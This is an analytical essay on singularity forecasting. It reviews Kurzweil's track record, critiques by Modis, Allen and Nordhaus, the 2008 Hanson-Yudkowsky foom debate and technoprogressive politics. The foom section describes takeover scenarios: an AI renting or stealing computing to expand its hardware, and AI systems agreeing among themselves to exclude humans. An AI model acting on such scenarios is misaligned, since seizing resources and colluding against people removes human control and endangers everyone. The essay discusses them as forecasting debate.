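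Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The growth curve does not determine this threshold, and with a doubling every year, a threshold of a million would have put the singularity in 2035.

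Only the first part of this chain, the fall in the cost of computing during the twentieth century, is based on data, and Kurzweil chose which machines to include. His extrapolation of the trend was roughly right about the kind of progress but too optimistic about its speed. The brain's capacity is an estimate, the software date was a guess, and 2045 is a convention. The sixteen-year gap between his two dates also depends on his belief that progress will stay on its historical curve. If human-level AI sped up its own development as much as Yudkowsky expected, sixteen years would be far too long.

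Kurzweil also makes the broader claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate in 2000. Computing speed can be measured in calculations per second, but nobody has defined a unit for progress in general, so it is hard to see what observation could confirm or refute this number.

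### How often has he been right?

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* listed predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 (78%) entirely correct, 12 (8%) "essentially correct", 17 (12%) partially correct and 3 (2%) wrong. Admirers often repeat the figure of 86%, which combines the first two categories.

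The researcher Stuart Armstrong organised independent reviews of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019. The first, *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* summarised the 2009 results as roughly half right and half wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for ten-year predictions.

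The second review was larger, and its results were much worse. Armstrong divided the 2019 list into 105 statements, and 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot reported that they rated about a quarter of the predictions true (12%) or weakly true (12%) and two-thirds false (52%) or weakly false (15%), with 10% undecided.

Much of the gap between 86% and about half comes from how the judges treated dates and wording. Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was only a few years from coming true, arguing that his book made predictions for decades, not exact years. In his instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told his volunteers to ask whether a statement was true in 2019. Kurzweil also read his own words generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct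 because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small iPods as pins. A reader in 1999 would probably have pictured something else. But vague sentences can also count against a forecaster, since a judge who misunderstands one is more likely to call it false.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* shows the problem with reading Kurzweil's predictions generously. In a 2005 talk, he predicted that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which Marcott reports in *Prediction* as meaning that they would become small enough to embed in everyday things. If smartphones fit that description, the prediction is true but almost uninformative, because people in his audience already owned smartphones.

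None of these percentages measures skill very well. Armstrong told his assessors to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. A better test would compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other informed people expected in 1999. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* began this comparison and noticed that Kurzweil's worst errors were about hardware and biology. His predictions about speech recognition, machine translation and neural networks were better, and they would have seemed unlikely to anyone extrapolating from the methods used in 1999. This is odd for Kurzweil's theory, because the hardware forecasts were the ones that came directly from his curves.

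### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes, $20,000 in total, will go to a charity of the winner's choice. In the test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and with people and tries to tell them apart. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a life among other people, and that a machine could not pick these up from text. Kurzweil thought a machine could learn enough by reading.

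Under their rules, three judges each talk for two hours with the machine and with each of three human volunteers. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. The best-known published result came from a much easier test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations, when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. Two hours give a judge far more chances to find a weakness, and the machine would also have to hide what it does better than people, such as answering a hard mathematical question instantly. Even so, Kapor's argument that a machine could not learn to talk like a person from text now looks wrong.

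Kurzweil kept both of his dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024. He expects tiny robots to connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He also expects medicine to reach the point where each year of research adds at least a year to the life expectancy of people who look after themselves. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he predicted that this would happen around 2032.

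Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up far better than his average forecast. By his own account, most experts at a Stanford conference soon after his 1999 book thought it would take about a century. With three years to go, many researchers and company heads consider a date around 2029 plausible. He deserves credit for making this prediction when few others did and for keeping the date through long periods when it looked foolish. His biological forecasts have no comparable support. Drug trials take years, and nobody has built anything like the robots he described.

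### S-curves without an end

The physicist Theodore Modis supplied much of the historical data in *The Singularity Is Near* and became one of its most persistent critics. He argues that anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit, so Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an endless exponential. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it first followed. By half its ceiling, the gap has grown to an obvious 50%.

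*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) follows the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That is a fair answer, since he accepts that physics sets a limit but thinks it is far above the human level. Modis has also had trouble finding ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. A ceiling must be much harder to find for technology as a whole than for a percentage, which cannot exceed 100.

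Progress in AI up to December 2026 offers little support for Modis. Computing power per dollar is growing more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, but companies have made up for this by buying far more chips and finding better algorithms, and the systems' abilities have not levelled off. This is what Kurzweil's chain of S-curves predicts, but it doesn't refute Modis, because a curve with a distant ceiling would look the same. World population also showed no obvious sign of slowing for thirty years after its growth rate began to fall, so the growth rate is a better guide to an approaching limit than the level.

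### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later funded a large brain research institute, criticised the software step in Kurzweil's argument. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT's *Technology Review*. They argued that the law of accelerating returns describes the past and is not guaranteed to keep holding. A singularity would require much better software as well as faster hardware, and they thought this software would depend on a deep scientific understanding of the human mind. They argued that such understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and specialised theories they need, which slows them down. They called this the "complexity brake".

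Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because its design is contained in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and only about half of those concern the brain. Most of the brain's complexity, he said, comes from repeating and adjusting the same few patterns. He also pointed to Watson, an IBM system that had acquired its knowledge by reading and had just beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The genome argument is weak, because the length of a set of instructions is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what they do. The genome also operates only inside a living cell, which adds a great deal of chemistry that the genome does not encode.

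Watson was a better example than either side could have known, because the engineers who built language models trained large neural networks on text without waiting for a theory of the mind, and they understood the results poorly. By October 2026, Li and colleagues note, a single internal OpenAI model had produced more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs. The complexity brake may well exist in neuroscience, where progress has been slow, but it did not stop AI, because AI did not depend on neuroscience in the way Allen and Greaves assumed. Kurzweil had made much the same assumption when he called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software. The brake still matters for the parts of his programme that need an understanding of biology, such as the merger of brains and machines that defines his 2045 prediction.

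### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, asked how a coming singularity would affect economic statistics. The central question in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", a 2015 working paper that he published in revised form in 2021, is how easily firms and consumers can substitute computing for labour, machines and ordinary goods. If they can do so easily, computing will make up a growing share of the economy, and its rapid improvement will raise overall growth. If they can't, the slowly improving parts of the economy will take up most spending and hold growth down, however cheap computers become.

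Before a singularity, productivity growth should accelerate, the share of income going to owners of capital should rise towards 100%, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Most tests of these predictions came out negative. The capital share was rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that the trend would need about another century. Fisher and Severini point out that productivity growth has slowed in most industrial countries over recent decades, the opposite of what Kurzweil's law suggests.

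Kurzweil generally answers economists that their statistics miss most of the benefits of information technology. They count a phone at a few hundred dollars, though its computing power would have cost a fortune in 1965, and they miss much of the value of free online services. The argument has some merit. But to hide an acceleration, the unmeasured benefits would have to be large and growing faster and faster. Even then, people would still be spending most of their money on housing, health care and other things that computers have not made cheap.

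The advance of AI affects Nordhaus's conclusion more than his method. His data come from an economy in which people used computers as tools. AI agents can replace some of those people, which is the kind of substitution his model requires. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human workday, though OpenAI stressed that human direction and other bottlenecks still mattered. One AI company is a tiny part of the world economy, and proofs of theorems do not appear in national accounts. Nordhaus's tests remain a good way to check whether a transformation has spread beyond the laboratories. But a negative result for the 2010s is weak evidence about the 2040s, because the technology that would cause the change did not yet exist.

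### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think these arguments are less technical than they look. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. They think the two camps differ mainly over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technology tends to accelerate, grow steadily or stagnate. Technical knowledge does not settle any of these questions, so people rely on beliefs about how technology has developed in the past.

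Kurzweil and Modis both believe that one curve can describe technological history, and disagree only about its shape. Other sceptics reject the attempt to fit such a curve. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years. Kurzweil, by contrast, extends his law back to the Big Bang, which has led many critics to call it a religious idea. The American historian Henry Adams did something similar in 1904, when he derived a "law of acceleration" from the growth of coal production. He later predicted that human thought would reach something like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

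Fisher and Severini are right about forecasts of this kind, which depend mostly on the choice of curve. Their claim is less convincing for AI in 2026 than it was when they wrote in January 2025, because some of the questions now have partial answers. They cite Acemoglu's argument that systems which learn from human examples will not do better than humans, but AI has since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. How much further the progress will go is still partly a judgement about history. The founding of OpenAI fits their warning that people who believe a transformation is inevitable have a reason to race to be first, which makes the transformation more likely.

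### Kurzweil's reach

Kurzweil brought the singularity to readers Vinge and Yudkowsky had not reached. In February 2011, *Time* put the idea on its cover with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article presented Kurzweil's curves, his hopes for long life and some of the objections to millions of readers. Many of them have since understood "singularity" to mean Kurzweil's version.

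Singularity University taught the same ideas to business people. Kurzweil founded it in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the X Prize competitions, and it opened the following year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley, with funding from Google and others. It was not an accredited university. It charged about $25,000 for a summer course of nine or ten weeks and ran shorter programmes for executives, teaching them to expect exponential change in computing, biotechnology and other fields. Most of the teaching concerned business plans for the next few years, and students could find it useful without accepting Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045.

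In December 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. This was an important endorsement because Google had the money and computers to pursue human-level AI. His team contributed to the feature that suggests short replies in Gmail. Other groups at Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, so he probably influenced what people there thought possible more than he influenced the technology itself. His title is now "AI Visionary". Fisher and Severini find his style of argument well beyond Google. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman wrote that technological progress follows an exponential curve and that the future it leads to is unstoppable.

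## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Kurzweil forecast progress for the world as a whole, whereas in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how evenly it would be spread. They debated whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, or whether many firms would advance together by trading and copying ideas. They wrote mostly in November and December on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, and met for a live debate in 2011. Yudkowsky's institute collected the posts, a transcript and some later essays in a book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

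"Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise in one AI's abilities, meaning one that took weeks or hours and happened within a single AI system, not across the whole economy. The AI would end up far more intelligent than any person or rival machine, and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades. Ten days later he added that a rise lasting two years would still be enough for his argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it.

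Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single AI written by programmers would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. According to researcher Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put this chance at less than 1% and Yudkowsky at more than 10%.

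### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden rise

Yudkowsky measured the power of an optimisation process, such as natural selection or a human mind, by how small a target it can hit among a vast number of possibilities. Almost all arrangements of a car's parts are useless for travel, so an engineer who assembles a working car has hit a very small target.

Yudkowsky argued that the processes behind all past progress had barely changed themselves. Natural selection built brains, but the brains did not redesign natural selection. People then built science and technology with brains that stayed the same. He thought that steady pressure from natural selection had improved brains at a linear or slightly accelerating rate, and that steady human intelligence had produced exponential or faster growth in technology. An AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would, in his view, break this pattern because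 its work would improve the intelligence doing it.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his post of 1 December, Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $100 over ten years if the owner spends each payment. If the owner buys more bonds with the payments, the annual income grows and the total rises exponentially. In symbols, feedback replaces y = f(t), where output depends only on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated. He didn't think such equations could describe a real AI, and drew only the rough conclusion that a self-improving system should "either flatline or FOOM", because a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

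Feedback alone does not support this conclusion. In the simple model of returns to research effort (r), growth continues indefinitely without exploding for every value of r between 0 and 1, which is a wide range. Yudkowsky could reply that most such growth would look either frozen or instantaneous to people, because computers work on a different timescale. But then the argument depends on how high the returns are and how fast the system runs, and he needed evidence about both.

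Yudkowsky took his evidence from evolution. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced it by trial and error in a few million years, with no sign that each step took much longer than the last. He inferred that diminishing returns had not set in by the human level, and he saw no reason why they should begin exactly there. Human reasoning has many known flaws, and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second.

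Hanson objected that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. The flaws suggest that better minds are possible, but they tell us little about how quickly anyone could find the improvements. He also explained human success differently. Language let people accumulate innovations over generations, and such culture brings little benefit until it passes a threshold, so humans could have surpassed chimpanzees without a much better brain design.

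Yudkowsky also expected jumps in AI capability from sources other than self-improvement. A single insight can make a whole class of problems easy, as calculus did in physics. An AI might also rent or steal computers, expanding onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Such a jump could set off rapid self-improvement in a system that had been improving too slowly to matter.

### Hanson's growth modes

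Hanson had argued since 1998 that the world economy has grown in a sequence of exponential "modes", each much faster than the one before. In round numbers, the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years after the spread of farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The first change made growth about 250 times faster and the second about 67 times faster. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

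Hanson also took the prospect of major change seriously. In December 2008 he wrote that historical trends suggested watching for such a change within the next century, with a transition lasting several years. He thought the most likely cause was brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of scanned human brains. Ems could work for wages, and their owners could copy them cheaply.

Hanson doubted that one project would capture the gains. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the rise of humans, but people who adopted farming or industry late still benefited, which Hanson attributed mainly to knowledge having become easier to copy. He also pointed out that economic history contains dozens of feedback loops but only three jumps in growth, counting the arrival of humans. He considered an AI's ability to redesign itself one more such loop. Three events are a very small sample, and Hanson himself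 called them a "useful, if weak" guide.

Hanson's best concrete example was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. It then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a useful technology needs thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. In a later post he compared minds to cities, which work because people have got many details right, and which no single brilliant theory could greatly improve.

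Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting", because a better mouse does not improve the brain that designs the next one. That difference is real, but Hanson's example also concerns how much a small group can discover alone. A group of AI systems would face the same limit unless it could do the work of the whole community.

Much of the exchange was about which comparisons to trust. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on other problems, since it is easy to invent a theory that fits the past. Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category nearly settles the argument in advance. He preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence. Hanson's approach protects well against self-deception, but it works badly when the cause really is new. When Yudkowsky asked whether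 it would have helped anyone foresee human intelligence, Hanson admitted that it might not have.

### Who would share the gains?

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff because AI programs in 2008 had almost nothing in common. He argued that two programs with different designs would form different internal concepts of an apple, so neither could use what the other had learned, and an improvement to one program's code would be useless to the other. Hanson replied that most technologies begin in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then converge. He expected AI developers to adopt common standards and exchange improvements once they had customers.

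Even if Hanson was right about this, Yudkowsky thought people would still be in danger. AI systems might share improvements with each other but not with biological brains, which would make humanity "like a country that no one can invest in". Hanson thought that AI systems would need property rights and other institutions to keep peace among themselves, and that exterminating people would threaten those institutions. Yudkowsky thought the AI systems could easily agree to exclude humans, who would be slow and defenceless. A distributed takeoff is therefore not necessarily safe. It prevents a single project from seizing control, but people would still depend on machines having a reason to keep the laws that protect them.

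### How far a simple general method would go

Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", meaning the basic design of a mind, and that a few deep insights would supply it. He did not think programmers could make a machine that matched people in a field such as biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. Hanson thought deep insights were rare and expected progress to come from many specific improvements and skills.

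Yudkowsky was right about breadth. In December 2026 the same general models write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, and their developers did not build a separate module for each subject. But he had not expected neural networks to produce this breadth. When asked in a conversation whether he was using them, he answered "emphatically not". He also mocked the hope of creating intelligence with a huge computer and no understanding of how intelligence works, which is very close to what companies have since done.

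Yudkowsky's *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* gives a clearer test of his views because it lists the paths he thought AI could take. One was a system that performs many tasks well and already uses huge amounts of hardware, but cannot redesign itself. Its developers might improve it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He considered this unlikely and said it would "count as a hit against me to some degree". This scenario describes AI up to about 2024 well.

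He also listed paths that he expected never to happen. In one, developers push such a system past the level of a very clever person, and it keeps improving smoothly with no intelligence explosion. AI has already overtaken the best people in some fields, and so far no explosion has followed. Its abilities are too uneven to say that it has passed the level he meant, but each further year of steady progress would be stronger evidence against his prediction.

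### How much knowledge and computing it would need

Hanson thought a mind's "content", the many particular things it has learned, mattered more than its architecture. In *I Heart Cyc* he praised Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. He expected that teams working on serious AI projects would want to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained words without understanding, and that he would not fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

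Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which no leading AI system uses. It is less clear who was right about the wider question of content. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that centuries of accumulated human knowledge matter little compared with a good architecture. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

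The language models that followed support Hanson more. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and no one has built a comparably general system without such material. But the models learn from this text directly, which is much closer to the learning Yudkowsky described than to Lenat's method of entering knowledge by hand. Since 2024 companies have also trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own successes and go beyond its human examples.

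Yudkowsky made a much worse prediction about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, though he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate". In 2011 Hanson wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing resources. The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* considers this one of Hanson's clearest successes, noting that the computing power used in large training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a rise of roughly 65,000 times. Leading companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing.

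One reader of the post objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a description of modern algorithms than from modern chips. That may be true, and nobody knows how little computing the best possible algorithm would need. Present costs show what current methods require. They rule out Yudkowsky's expectation that a small team with a few clever ideas and modest hardware would reach human-level AI first. But a later algorithm could still make far better use of the computers that companies have already bought.

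### How far the leaders would pull ahead

Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread" if AI designs remained as different as they were in 2008. They became more similar as OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's transformer and nearly every other leading developer adopted it too. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method.

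Hanson predicted the state of competition in AI much better than Yudkowsky did. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the most capable, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. Ideas spread between developers through published papers, employees who change jobs, and the training of one model on another's answers.

Yudkowsky was less wrong about the direct exchange of learned knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* gives examples of developers combining two neural networks by averaging their weights. Several readers replied that this works only for networks that share their early training, so unrelated language models still cannot exchange knowledge this way. Companies mostly copy each other's methods and outputs, then pay to train their own models. Training is so expensive that only a few companies can compete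 at the frontier, far fewer than the large community of developers Hanson had imagined.

### How the two men have scored it

Yudkowsky thinks events have favoured him. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued for. He also recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain for car design. The LessWrong post reports that a search of the book did not find this argument. The book does contain the claim about breadth, but Yudkowsky said little about how simple the design would be.

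Hanson has not conceded the main point either. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* from September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and he had heard no compelling reason to hurry. This advice assumed there was plenty of time, and it now looks poor. The brain emulations he predicted have also made little progress, while ordinary AI has advanced much faster than he expected.

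The LessWrong post gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, mainly for his predictions about computing and sharing. That is a reasonable verdict on how AI developed up to 2023, but it does not extend to foom. Hanson's general principles did better than his specific bets on Cyc and ems. Yudkowsky understood how general AI could be but badly misjudged what it would cost and who would build it.

### Christiano's version of the argument

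As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Christiano took over the case for gradual change with a 2018 essay that revised some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. His version does not depend on emulations. He expects many people to build a slightly worse version of any transformative AI before someone builds the AI itself, so the economic effects will appear early. As a test, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Neither doubling has happened, and the slower one alone would require growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. Yudkowsky thought AI might add little to measured output before it became dangerous, so the absence of rapid growth does not reassure him.

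Christiano and Yudkowsky found one nearer-term test of their views, which was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it, each scoring 35 points out of 42. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, since he had also thought it unlikely. The two rival companies' matching scores in the same month fit Hanson's picture of shared progress better than the picture of a single project far ahead of the others.

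### What full automation would test

Yudkowsky expected the largest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. AI systems already do a growing share of that research, but people still direct it. Events since 2008 have therefore tested only Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions about the period before that point. Evidence from human-led research cannot establish how strongly AI's improvements to itself will feed back into further progress once people are no longer needed.

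The leading companies may not stay as close in capability as they are now. Suppose rivals always take six months to copy the leader. If the capability of the leader's systems doubles every year, the leader is only about 41% ahead. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the leader's systems are 64 times as capable as its rivals'. Copying might speed up too, because rivals would have their own AI researchers, but they cannot copy a method the leader keeps secret or train on the answers of a model it has not released.

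## The technoprogressive movement and its 2014 declaration

Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to predict how widely the gains from AI would spread. Technoprogressives think this depends on politics, for AI and for every other technology that could change human life. Two writers supplied most of the early theory. In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes (2004) argued that technologies that push the boundaries of being human could greatly improve people's lives if democracies controlled them. Dale Carrico, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, defined the word "technoprogressive" in a series of essays the following year. Hughes had called his position "democratic transhumanism", but he and his allies soon adopted the new term, which Hughes called "much more elegant" in an interview for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

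### Progress in two senses

Carrico defined technoprogressives in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005) as those who assume that new technology can and should free people, so long as democratic authorities regulate it and everyone it affects gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits. By this standard, a cure that only rich people can afford is not true progress. Political reform is not enough either, because a fairer society still needs better medicine and cleaner energy. The definition makes more sense as a claim about when progress is complete, because taken literally it would mean that vaccines were not progress until most people could get them.

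In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) traced both kinds of progress to the Enlightenment. Nineteenth-century socialists and feminists were generally enthusiastic about science. Hughes thought this changed after the Second World War, when Nazi eugenics, the atomic bomb and pollution made much of the left suspicious of technology. Libertarians then took over the optimism the left had abandoned, and Hughes wanted the left to take it back.

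Hughes originally justified his programme by its effect on happiness. He argued that people are happier when they control their own lives, and that technology and democracy are the two main ways to gain control. He later gave up this argument. In *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, an interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024), he said that drugs or brain stimulation may one day make people content without improving anything else about their lives. A government that aimed only at happiness could then just hand out pills. "But we can't make them freer with pills," he said. He now thinks policy should expand what people are able to do, an approach he takes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. This is a better foundation for a democratic theory, which ought to object when people are content but have no power.

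### Bodies, consent and access

Technoprogressives defend "morphological freedom", Sandberg's term for the right to modify oneself as one wishes. Sandberg derived this right from the idea that people own their bodies. Carrico preferred to base it on diversity and consent. He thought a right to change one's body must include an equal right to leave it alone, so a deaf person who values deafness should be free to keep it. He warned that people who treat "enhancement" as an objective standard may push everyone towards a single idea of good health while believing they are making people freer.

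Carrico connected bodily freedom to left-wing economics by arguing that consent means little unless people have reliable information, health care and a guaranteed income. Someone with no savings who joins a dangerous drug trial for the fee, for example, has agreed to it, but only because the alternatives were worse. A libertarian who counts any voluntary contract as free would disagree with Carrico, and much of the dispute between the two camps is about this question.

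Hughes had a more direct argument for universal access. If enhancement is left to the market, wealthy parents will buy their children better health and higher intelligence, and class differences will become biological. He therefore wanted national health insurance to cover enhancement. *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (Hughes, 2009) later proposed only "selective inclusion" in a basic health plan, presumably because no plan can pay for everything. Universal access may also conflict with Carrico's right to refuse. If the state offers every child a better memory, parents who decline put their child at a disadvantage.

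### Who counts as a person

Hughes thinks that rights belong to persons, and that a being is a person because of its mind, not its species. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) uses this "personhood ethics" to support rights for great apes and robots but not for fetuses or the brain-dead. In a 2013 IEET survey, 81% of technoprogressive respondents said that harmless robots which think and feel like human beings should have human rights, compared with 54% of other respondents.

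Any test of mental capacity can exclude beings as well as include them. A newborn baby or a person with severe dementia may have less self-awareness than an adult chimpanzee, but most people would not accept that this weakens their claim to life. Hughes told Vilaça and colleagues that he wrote *Citizen Cyborg* partly to prevent a related danger, a future in which beings with certain characteristics have rights and the others are property. He proposes equal rights for all beings at the same level of consciousness, but someone would still have to decide where the levels are.

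### A third political axis

According to Hughes, twentieth-century politics had two main axes. The economic axis divided people over taxes, welfare and trade unions, and the cultural axis over religion, nationalism and minority rights. He thought biotechnology was creating a third axis, with transhumanists at one end and bioconservatives, who oppose altering human nature, at the other. Because the left and the right each included both transhumanists and bioconservatives, he expected new alliances.

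Hughes's best example came from 2002, when Republicans in Congress backed a bill to make embryo cloning research a crime. Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing critic of biotechnology, circulated a petition that implicitly endorsed the bill, and more than a hundred bioethicists and progressive activists signed it. Hughes reported that many of them had not realised they were supporting criminal penalties, so the petition is weaker evidence of a new alliance than it first appears.

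Hughes drew a strategy from the three axes. Technoprogressives could work with libertarians to defend enhancement and with left-wing bioconservatives to demand safety rules and universal health care. Carrico rejected the idea of a separate axis and saw no reason for tactical alliances with either group.

Carrico turned out to be right about the axis. In 2016 Hughes still insisted that the politics of technology was three-dimensional, but he told Vilaça and colleagues that this was the big mistake in *Citizen Cyborg*. Attitudes to technology had proved to depend closely on attitudes to religion, sexuality, race and nationalism. "It's all part of our existing politics," he said. The mistake hurt the small movement because it had planned its alliances around a realignment that did not happen.

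### The contest inside organised transhumanism

When Hughes began writing about transhumanist politics, he thought most transhumanists were libertarians. In IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he attributed much of their politics to "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He thought people who cared only about individual liberty had no good answer to public worries about safety and inequality.

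Hughes and Bostrom founded IEET in 2005, by Hughes's account, as a left-of-centre think tank to work alongside the World Transhumanist Association. They limited it to people who accepted democratic government and public services, which avoided many of the association's internal arguments. Hughes also explained in IEET (2016) that they left "transhumanism" out of the name so that academics could take part without sharing the movement's stigma.

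Some libertarians complained that the association had become socialist. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, answered them on the Extropians' email list with the results of two membership surveys. Hughes himself had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, but only 14% of members in the first survey and 17% in the second chose a socialist label. More than 1,100 people in total answered the surveys. The table groups their answers and adds a later poll, reported in *Transhumanists*, that Pellissier (2012) ran for the Terasem Movement, another transhumanist organisation. "Left" covers everyone from American liberals to communists.

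| Survey | Left | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2003 | 35% | 23% |
| World Transhumanist Association, 2005 | 38% | 22% |
| Terasem, 2012 (818 respondents) | 54% | 27% |

The left outnumbered the libertarians each time, though Hughes exaggerated a little when he later wrote that the ratio was two to one. In 2005 it was about 1.7 to one. The Terasem percentages are higher for both groups partly because that poll offered fewer options. Its organisers found respondents through Facebook and Twitter, so the results can't be generalised to all transhumanists.

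Despite its numbers, the left did not control organised transhumanism. According to Hughes, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned for the association's board in 2009 and pushed the left out, and Thiel's donations then made them dominant. Hughes was on the losing side, so his account is partisan. He also thought the 2008 financial crisis had made the old alliance harder to maintain, because economic policy had become too important to set aside.

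### How many expected a singularity?

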